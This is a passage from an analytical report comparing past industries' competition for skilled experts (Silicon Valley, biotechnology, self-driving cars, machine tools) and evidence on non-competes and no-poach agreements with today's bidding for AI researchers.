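Saxenian argues that knowledge spread quickly in Silicon Valley because engineers moved easily between companies and talked to people at other firms. Companies there specialised and bought what they needed from one another. Around Route 128, large companies made most things themselves and valued secrecy and loyalty. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the district's largest civilian employer, treated people who left as outcasts. Former managers of Hewlett-Packard, its Californian counterpart, started more than 18 companies between 1974 and 1984.

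Apollo, a company near Boston, brought out the first workstation, a powerful desktop computer for engineers, in 1980. Most observers thought it better than the one from Sun, Apollo's Californian competitor. But Apollo designed its own processor and operating system, while Sun bought nearly all its parts from other companies. This let Sun introduce four generations of major products in five years and sell its machines for half the price. Sun overtook Apollo in 1987. More than a dozen Apollo managers joined Sun only after that, so their knowledge can't explain its success.

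DEC's laboratory in Palo Alto is better evidence for Saxenian's view that location mattered. It developed advanced processors in the early 1980s, but headquarters ignored them. Insiders said the laboratory did more for Sun and another local company than for DEC. But its ideas reached those companies mainly through technical papers and local meetings, so this is an example of openness more than of hiring.

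Kenney and von Burg (1999), in *Technology, Entrepreneurship and Path Dependence*, challenged the cultural explanation, arguing that Silicon Valley and Route 128 had specialised in different technologies. Silicon Valley's chips were used in a huge range of products, which created openings for new companies, while Route 128 depended on minicomputers, a market that personal computers and workstations later destroyed. Silicon Valley also received three times as much venture capital, and California doesn't enforce most non-compete agreements.

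These causes are hard to separate with only two districts, especially since Saxenian chose her pairs of companies after the outcome was known. Route 128 was also the larger district in 1970, so its habits had not prevented earlier success. Saxenian answers that self-sufficient companies do well when technology changes slowly and badly when it changes fast. If she is right, mobility should help AI, where methods change within months. But the benefit would come from many companies combining their knowledge, not from a few companies outbidding everyone else.

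### Biotechnology

In the 1970s scientists learned to cut and join DNA, which let bacteria produce human proteins. Nearly everyone who could do this well worked at a university. Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and Marilynn Brewer studied how these people affected the new industry in *Intellectual Human Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises* (1998). They classed 327 scientists worldwide as stars based on how many genetic sequences they had discovered or reported. The stars were less than 1% of the authors in a major database of genetic sequences, but they had written about 17% of the articles.

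Companies usually offered star scientists shares, consulting fees or a seat on a scientific board, and often let them keep their professorships. Herbert Boyer, for example, co-founded Genentech in 1976 while remaining at the University of California, San Francisco. His stake was worth more than $60 million at the end of Genentech's first day of public trading in 1980.

Zucker and colleagues found that the number of active star scientists in an area strongly predicted when and where biotechnology companies started, even after allowing for the area's leading universities and supply of venture capital. But they identified stars from work published up to 1990, after many of the companies had started, so some scientists may have become stars partly because a company gave them money and equipment.

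In a related study of California, Zucker, Darby and Jeff Armstrong found that companies did better when stars published papers with the companies' own scientists. Other stars at nearby universities made almost no difference. A company evidently had to work with a star to benefit from the star's knowledge, which helps explain why one scientist could be worth so much to it.

The effect on pace was large at first. Genentech's team produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and it went on sale in the United States four years later. But Gary Pisano (2006) concluded in *Science Business* that biotechnology companies as a group had made almost no profit in three decades and weren't clearly more productive at developing drugs than established pharmaceutical companies. Star scientists had determined where the industry began, but they could do little to shorten clinical trials or make drugs less likely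 to fail.

Biotechnology moved some academic research towards commercial products, but it took fewer professors out of universities than AI has. A scientist who advised a company part-time could still teach and publish. Genentech also let its own researchers publish, which helped it recruit. Patents could protect a drug after publication, so Genentech had less to lose by publishing than a frontier lab would.

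### Self-driving cars from 2015

Self-driving cars are the closest of the four cases to AI, because software companies were bidding for machine-learning and robotics experts to reach a goal nobody had achieved. In early 2015 Uber hired about 40 people from the National Robotics Engineering Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The Wall Street Journal reported that Uber had offered some of them bonuses of hundreds of thousands of dollars and twice their old salaries. In 2016 Sebastian Thrun, the founder of Google's self-driving project, put the going rate for talent at $10 million a person, based on the prices companies were paying for start-ups.

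Google tried to keep the staff of its self-driving car project with bonuses linked to the project's value. Bloomberg reported in 2017 that the bonuses had grown so large that some early employees no longer needed the job, and that this had contributed to departures. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on the project, received about $120 million. He left in January 2016 to start Otto, a self-driving truck company, which Uber agreed to buy that August for shares worth up to about $680 million.

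Waymo, the company that Google's project became, sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that Levandowski had downloaded 14,000 confidential files before leaving. Uber settled a year later for shares then worth about $245 million, and Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. The settlement meant that Uber had paid twice for the same expertise, which didn't give it a working service.

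The bidding created many more teams. Former Google and Uber staff led two of the best-funded start-ups, Argo AI and Aurora, and General Motors bought another, Cruise. In 2016 Ford promised to have cars without steering wheels in a taxi service by 2021. Instead, most of the big spenders withdrew:

| Company | What happened |
|---|---|
| Uber | Agreed in December 2020 to hand its self-driving unit to Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora |
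| Argo AI, backed by Ford and Volkswagen | Closed in October 2022 |
| Cruise, owned by General Motors | Lost its robotaxi funding in December 2024, after more than $10 billion of spending |

Waymo reached the goal despite losing many of its early leaders. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and Baidu and other companies were running driverless taxis in China. Uber now offers rides in Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta. Driverless taxis are a real business in 2026, but they serve only selected cities and arrived years later than many companies had predicted.

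The companies that relied most on costly bidding for experts evidently didn't get close to their goal. The effect of competition on the whole field is harder to judge. It may have led Google's parent company to keep funding Waymo, and the high pay attracted newcomers. But it also spread experienced people across teams that duplicated one another's work, and most of those teams never launched a lasting taxi service.

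Self-driving car companies were also short of road experience and public trust. A self-driving car has to cope with rare events, and engineers need long periods of testing to find and fix its mistakes. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber suspended its road tests for months. In 2023 California withdrew Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged an injured woman along the road. More star engineers could not have made up for the missing experience or trust. In the terms economists use for AI research, skilled people and testing were complements.

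The bidding changed the direction of robotics, at least for a time. The Carnegie Mellon centre had built robots for farms, mines and the armed forces, and the people who left for Uber switched to working on cars.

### Broad training or a few experts

These cases are about which companies and districts succeeded, while the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why some countries gained more than others from new technology. In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021), he argues that economic leadership went to countries that spread general-purpose technologies through many industries, and not necessarily to those that invented them. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving and have uses almost everywhere.

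Ding's main example is late nineteenth-century machine tools. In the Stanford HAI interview *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), he says that Britain, France and Germany were all scientifically more advanced than the United States. But Britain trained too few mechanical engineers, and Germany taught many engineers theory without connecting them to industry. The United States founded public colleges that taught practical engineering, and the number of its universities rose from fewer than 20 to more than 100 within a few decades. American factories then adopted machine tools more widely than their competitors.

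Ding thinks governments make the same mistake with AI when they concentrate on leading experts and breakthroughs. He would spend more on training ordinary engineers and helping smaller companies use existing technology. On this view, an economy gains little if one frontier lab pays $100 million to hire a researcher from another, because the more important shortage is of ordinary engineers.

The history of synthetic dyes suggests that a few experts can still be essential. Germany led this industry before the First World War. Braguinsky cites research showing that American companies couldn't catch up, even with full access to German patents, until the chemical company DuPont hired leading German chemists. Britain set up a company to copy the German system, but it failed, and a journal of the time blamed unskilled staff. Broad training in chemistry would have helped both countries, but it couldn't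 quickly replace people who had run the processes.

The dye industry's history is consistent with Ding's argument, because leading one industry is different from leading a whole economy. A few experts may determine who can make a technology, while thousands of ordinary engineers determine how widely others use it. Cotton spinning needed both, because the first few engineers chose the right machines and the hundreds who followed made it possible to run large mills throughout the country.

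AI may also require less widespread training than machine tools did. A factory needed engineers to install and adapt its machines, but anyone with a web browser can use a language model, and the model can help write the software that connects it to other systems. Ding said in 2022 that AI's effect on national productivity might take four decades to appear. If models keep making AI easier to adopt, that effect could appear much sooner, and being first would then be worth more than his examples suggest.

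### How far the comparison holds

In all four cases, a few people knew things that others couldn't learn quickly from documents, and companies that worked with them gained an advantage. The field gained most when that knowledge spread, whether through a trade association, licences or new companies. Experts also needed other things to be effective, such as good managers in cotton or years of road testing for cars. None of the cases shows that paying more for experts by itself made a field advance faster, and the price often rose because the field was already promising.

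The company that trained or hired the best people also did not always keep its lead. Fairchild's employees could set up on their own for little money, and the company declined after they left. Waymo lost many leaders but still won, with a parent company that could fund it for more than a decade.

The most important difference between the early semiconductor industry and AI is probably the cost of starting a competitor. Fairchild started with a loan of $1.38 million, worth roughly $16 million today. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends that much on computing power in under four hours. A researcher who leaves a frontier lab can start a company, but can't train a leading model without billions of dollars from investors. Departures are therefore less likely to produce 126 new competitors and more likely to move people between a few rich companies. In this respect AI looks more like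 Japanese cotton spinning, where large firms absorbed the rest. *The Role of Scientists and Engineers in Inventions and Their Allocation* (Yamaguchi, 2024) argues that lessons from Japan's industrialisation apply to new industries where specialists are scarce and very large companies drive innovation.

AI may also offer a single, very large prize. Dozens of chip companies could prosper at once because customers needed many kinds of chip, and a spinning mill that came second could still sell its yarn. The whole cotton industry benefited from its few engineers because knowledge was shared, but AI labs have little reason to share what they know if only the first to finish can win. If several labs finish close together, the older cases will be a better guide.

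Finally, none of these industries could automate its experts' work. Japan ended its shortage of engineers by training more of them, which took about two decades. AI labs may end their shortage of researchers by building systems that do the research. If they do, students drawn to the field by high pay would graduate into a profession that needs fewer people.

The choice of cases also creates a bias. Braguinsky warns that research on how industries develop deals almost entirely with successes, which makes it hard to tell what caused them. Suppose 20 industries bid heavily for experts and five of them flourished. A historian who studied only those five would find heavy bidding every time and might conclude that it led to success, although the other 15 had also bid heavily and failed.

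Cotton spinning is an unusually useful case because records survive from both the failed government mills and the successful private ones. Both groups took part in the same trade association but relied on people with very different knowledge. Governments have since tried to copy Silicon Valley in Brittany, Malaysia and Australia, and Braguinsky attributes the failure of those projects to bad incentives, a lack of competence or both. Even within Silicon Valley, many more of the companies descended from Fairchild failed than succeeded. Self-driving cars are the only one of the four cases here in which most of the well-known bidders lost. AI companies bidding for researchers can't yet know which of these industries theirs will resemble.

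## What happened when skilled people were kept from moving?

If competition for skilled people speeds up innovation, stopping them from changing jobs should slow it down. Governments and employers have tried to stop them many times. In some places, the law on changing jobs changed for reasons unrelated to how innovative local companies were, so researchers could compare those places with others where it stayed the same. This comparison is closer to an experiment than the history of any one industry is.

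Such comparisons can still mislead. Companies may respond to a new law by keeping more inventions secret, so patents can fall even when the number of new ideas doesn't. Inventors may also move somewhere with looser rules, so that one region gains the inventions another loses. Restrictions reduce both job offers from rivals and the spread of knowledge, which makes it hard to tell which of the two mattered.

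### Britain's ban on emigrating artisans

From 1718, British law made it a crime to recruit skilled workers, such as metalworkers and clockmakers, for jobs in foreign countries. A first offence carried a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison. Workers who ignored an official warning to come home within six months lost the right to inherit property in Britain. In 1750, Parliament raised the penalty to £500 and a year in prison for each worker recruited. Other laws banned the export of textile machinery.

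Many skilled workers left Britain despite the ban. Samuel Slater, who had trained at an English cotton mill, sailed to New York in 1789 posing as a farm labourer. He had memorised the designs, and by the end of 1790 he had cotton-spinning machines running in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, built textile machines in what is now Belgium from 1799. Parliament repealed the ban on emigration in 1824, after a committee heard that skilled workers were leaving anyway, but kept restrictions on exporting machinery until 1843.

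The ban may still have delayed foreign competitors, but there is no similar country without a ban to compare Britain with. It was also unusually hard to enforce, because port officials couldn't tell a cotton spinner from a farmhand. A frontier lab can much more easily find out where its former researchers have gone.

### California and Michigan

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining or starting a competitor for a set time, typically one or two years. *Non-compete Agreements*, by Marx and Fleming, describes the first known case, in 1414, when an English judge threatened to jail an employer for trying to stop a former apprentice from dyeing cloth in the same town. Courts later accepted such terms if they were reasonable, and most American states still do. California has refused to enforce them since the nineteenth century.

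In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that Silicon Valley overtook Route 128 because California refused to enforce non-competes while Massachusetts enforced them. But California had the same rule in 1970, when Route 128 had more high-technology jobs than Silicon Valley, so the law can't be the whole explanation. A later study by Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found unusually frequent job changes in California's computer industry but not in its other industries. They couldn't rule out local culture as the cause.

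Michigan provided a better test because its legislature apparently changed the law by accident. A 1905 statute had made non-competes void. A general antitrust reform repealed it in March 1985, but there was no mention of non-competes in more than twenty pages of legislative analysis. Local lawyers soon noticed the change and wrote articles about it.

*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) followed 98,468 inventors who had patented in Michigan, or in ten states that continued not to enforce non-competes, before Michigan began enforcing them. It used the inventors' patents to identify job changes. These became more common in the other states, without a matching increase in Michigan. Marx and Fleming estimated that job changes in Michigan fell by 8.1% relative to the other states, and by more among inventors with highly specialised skills.

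The most obvious alternative explanation was trouble in the car industry, but the result became stronger when the researchers accounted for it. Inventors, especially the most productive ones, also became more likely to leave Michigan for states that didn't enforce non-competes. Other states therefore gained some of what Michigan lost, and the study can't show whether innovation slowed overall.

### Fewer patents across the country

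Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei addressed that question with nationwide US data in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023). They scored how easily employers could enforce non-competes in each state from 1991 to 2014. The scores changed 73 times, mostly because of court rulings in individual disputes, which are unlikely to depend on how innovative a state's companies are. For their main estimate, they compared 15 states where the law changed with 11 where it never did.

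When a state made non-competes easier to enforce, its citation-weighted patents fell by 16–18% for a change of average size. The effect grew over the following ten years. The drop doesn't seem to come from companies keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them. Listed companies did not report noticeably more use of trade secrets, and patents also fell for drugs and medical devices, which companies nearly always patent because competitors can easily copy them, though that last estimate is less certain.

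Technologies whose inventors were concentrated in states that tightened enforcement lost ground nationwide, so innovation did not simply move to other states. The estimates imply that if every state had tightened enforcement by the average amount, patenting in a typical technology would have fallen by 23%.

A separate study, *Innovation through Labor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2024), found a 13% fall in patents. A revised version, *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, reports a larger effect on the most novel patents.

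The reason patents fell so much is less clear. Johnson and colleagues found that inventors changed jobs only 3.5% less often, so if the lost moves explain most of the drop in patents, each move must have spread a lot of knowledge. Patents that cited other American companies' work fell more than those that didn't, but over the full ten years the difference could be due to chance. Also, fewer new companies opened, which could explain some of the drop in patents.

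The main estimate leaves out California and Washington, home to most of the American companies that now compete for AI researchers. Patenting there grew so fast in the 1990s that no other state was a fair comparison. Including the omitted states, if anything, made the estimated effect larger.

### Companies invest more when staff stay

The main argument for restrictions is that companies will spend more on research if departing staff can't take the results to a competitor. In the earlier example, a $100 million experiment would earn a lab $150 million over a year, but it isn't worth running if a departing employee takes the result to a competitor after four months. A six-month non-compete would delay the leak until month ten. The lab would then earn $125 million, so the experiment would be worth running.

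Johnson and colleagues found that listed companies spent 10.4% more on research and development after an average tightening of enforcement, but their number of patents fell by 26.8%. Together, the estimates imply roughly a third fewer patents per dollar of research spending.

Jeffers (2024), in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship*, combined LinkedIn career histories with changes in state law and also found that investment rose, but in buildings and equipment. ProMarket reports the figures from an earlier version, which covered eight legal changes between 2008 and 2014.

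| Outcome when non-competes became easier to enforce | Change | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Job changes by inventors | −3.5% | Johnson and colleagues |
| Departures for other jobs in the same industry | −12% | Jeffers, earlier version |
| New businesses in innovative industries | −3.1% | Johnson and colleagues |
| New companies in knowledge-intensive sectors | −18% | Jeffers, earlier version |
| Research spending by listed companies | +10.4% | Johnson and colleagues |
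| Patents, weighted by citations | −16% to −18% | Johnson and colleagues |

The evidence on investment isn't entirely consistent. Marx and Fleming cite a study by Garmaise in which companies did less research where non-competes were enforceable, perhaps because employees had less reason to improve their own skills.

A non-compete can also let the old employer charge the new one for releasing an employee. Nortel, for example, paid Motorola $11 million so that Motorola's chief operating officer could become Nortel's chief executive. In the model in Shi's *Optimal Regulation of Noncompete Contracts* (2023), employers charge more than is good for society, even after counting the extra training they provide. Using data on managers' contracts, Shi found that the best policy was close to a ban.

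### The no-poach agreements in Silicon Valley

California law stopped employers from binding their staff with noncompete agreements, but some employers agreed not to approach one another's employees. The U.S. Department of Justice describes these agreements in *Justice Department Requires Six High Tech Companies to Stop Entering into Anticompetitive Employee Solicitation Agreements*. Apple had made one with Adobe by May 2005, with Google by 2006 and with Pixar by April 2007. Google made a similar agreement with Intel and promised not to approach Intuit's staff. The companies kept "Do Not Call" lists, and the agreements covered every kind of job.

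Senior executives enforced the agreements themselves. In emails that Gibson reproduces, Apple's Steve Jobs complained to Google's Eric Schmidt about a recruiter who had contacted an Apple employee. Schmidt apologised and said Google would dismiss the recruiter within the hour, and Jobs replied with a smiley face.

In 2010 six companies settled with the Justice Department and promised not to make such agreements for five years. They admitted no wrongdoing, and Google said there was no evidence that its policy had affected wages, according to eWeek. Employees then sued for lost pay. Fortune (2015) reports that Judge Lucy Koh rejected a settlement of $324.5 million before approving one of $415 million from Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe. The practice may have been much wider, since Conversable Economist (2025) cites research by Posner and Zheng that counts more than forty technology companies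 in such agreements.

Gibson (2024), in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, tested Google's claim about wages. Gibson compared salaries that employees had reported to the website Glassdoor at companies in the agreements and at similar companies outside them, before and after the Justice Department's investigation. The agreements reduced salaries by 5.6%. The Upjohn Institute, which published the research, puts the loss at about $28,000 per worker over five years and at least $3.1 billion in total. The companies paid $435 million in damages, or about 14 cents for each dollar lost.

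Agreements not to poach each other's staff seem to have increased innovation at the companies that made them. In *Anti-Poaching Agreements, Corporate Hiring, and Innovation* (2022), Ferrés, Kankanhalli and Muthukrishnan found that these companies innovated more than comparable ones while the agreements lasted, and less after they ended. Muthukrishnan writes that companies sure of keeping their staff invested more in research and produced better patents, but that much of the financial gain went to senior executives.

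This is the best evidence that restricting poaching can help innovation, but it covers only the companies that took part. If they kept engineers who would have achieved more elsewhere, part of their gain came at others' expense. Apple and Google were also launching the iPhone and Android in those years, and might have pulled ahead even without the restrictions.

No-poach agreements may also do less harm to innovation than non-competes. An Apple engineer could still start a company, join one outside the agreements or apply to Google without an invitation. Apple could still learn from people it hired from companies outside the agreements. A strict non-compete rules out most of these options.

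### Current limits on AI researchers

The strictest known non-competes at a frontier lab are in Britain, where courts enforce those they consider reasonable. At Google DeepMind, staff who work on Gemini often face six-month restrictions, and senior researchers may face a year, according to former employees quoted by TechSpot. Some spend the time on "garden leave", paid in full but barred from working elsewhere. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) includes a complaint that a year is "forever in AI".

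Much of the criticism came from Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, a competitor that would gain if DeepMind's staff could leave sooner. But other former staff complained too, on similar grounds. One told HR Grapevine (2025) of colleagues who had considered moving to California to escape the restrictions, much as inventors left Michigan. Former staff also said that many start-ups can't wait six to twelve months for a recruit.

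DeepMind's once dominant share of hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa has declined despite the clauses. Nolan reports that Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI gained the most from the decline.

The British government may shorten these restrictions. In November 2025 it published a paper on possible reforms and invited comments until February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom*. One option is a three-month limit (Greenberg Traurig, 2025), which the previous government chose but never enacted. This would at least halve DeepMind's reported terms. Another option is to ban non-competes only for people below a certain salary, which would not help well-paid AI researchers. France, Germany, Italy and Poland require employers to compensate people during the restriction, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *Reform of non-compete clauses in UK employment contracts revisited*.

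The US Federal Trade Commission issued a rule banning most non-competes in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas set it aside that August, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. The law therefore still varies by state. Since 2025, Florida has allowed non-competes of up to four years for some well-paid staff. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google are all headquartered in California, where a researcher can resign from one and start at another without waiting.

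Regulators have also begun to examine acqui-hires. In September 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection AI's staff counted as a merger it could review, but cleared the deal. American regulators have reportedly looked into Amazon's deal with Adept and Google's with Character.AI. Merger reviews may discourage a company from hiring a whole team, but they don't stop it from hiring people one at a time.

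China has put some limits on AI researchers' travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Other press reports said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. It isn't clear how many people these measures affect. They might keep know-how in China, but they also make it harder for Chinese researchers to learn from colleagues abroad.

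The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips but has no general rule against Chinese AI companies opening offices and hiring engineers on its territory. World Journal reports that MiniMax was advertising 16 jobs in San Francisco in late 2026, including a head of research for its core models. In the chip industry, by contrast, American citizens and residents have needed a licence since October 2022 to support the production of certain advanced chips in China.

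### What stricter limits would do to AI development

Suppose every frontier lab could make departing researchers wait six months before joining a competitor. If a tenth of researchers moved each year, the field would lose 5% of its research time. If a 1% change in research staff changes output by about 0.35%, as Anthropic's spending suggests, research output would fall by just under 2%.

The delay would also make recruits' knowledge less useful. If AI methods improve six- to tenfold a year, a six-month-old training recipe needs 2.4 to 3.2 times as much computing power as the best current one. A recruit could still warn a new employer about failed experiments, but some of those warnings would come too late.

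Labs trying to catch up would probably lose the most. Meta, for example, would have had to wait months for its recruits from OpenAI. The best AI systems would be less affected at first, since the leading labs would keep most of their staff and could still learn from published research. The American patent studies suggest a larger loss over time, but they may not apply well to frontier labs, which rarely patent their best methods.

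Slower followers would give the leader a longer lead, which lets it take more precautions in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. But limits on changing employers in only one country could push researchers elsewhere, and limits that also covered start-ups would protect today's leaders from new competitors. Dario Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic within months of leaving OpenAI, which an enforceable one-year non-compete could have prevented.

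Researchers would bear much of the cost. If their pay fell by 5.6%, as in Gibson's study, someone earning $1 million a year would lose $56,000 a year. The few people whose pay depends mainly on rival offers could lose far more. Full pay during garden leave wouldn't make up for missing a rise in a new employer's shares. A grant of Anthropic shares worth $1 million at the April 2026 staff sale price would have been worth about $3.2 million at the November listing price.

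People who can't wait out a non-compete may leave their field. Marx interviewed 52 inventors in speech recognition, a branch of AI. Of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs, a quarter also changed industry, and they reported lower pay and fading skills. None of them had been to court, so the threat of a lawsuit was enough to make them switch. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that technical workers in Michigan also became more likely to switch industries after 1985, and earned less when they did.

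Many people choose a job without knowing that it comes with a non-compete. In a survey of engineers described by Marx and Fleming, nearly 70% of those asked to sign one received it only after accepting the offer, when they had already turned down other employers. AI researchers with several offers are better placed to negotiate, but only if they see the terms before turning the other offers down.

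Non-competes would also weaken researchers' influence over safety and company policy. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff could credibly threaten to move to Microsoft together because California law let them start there immediately. If non-competes had kept them from working for a year, the board would have had much less reason to give way.
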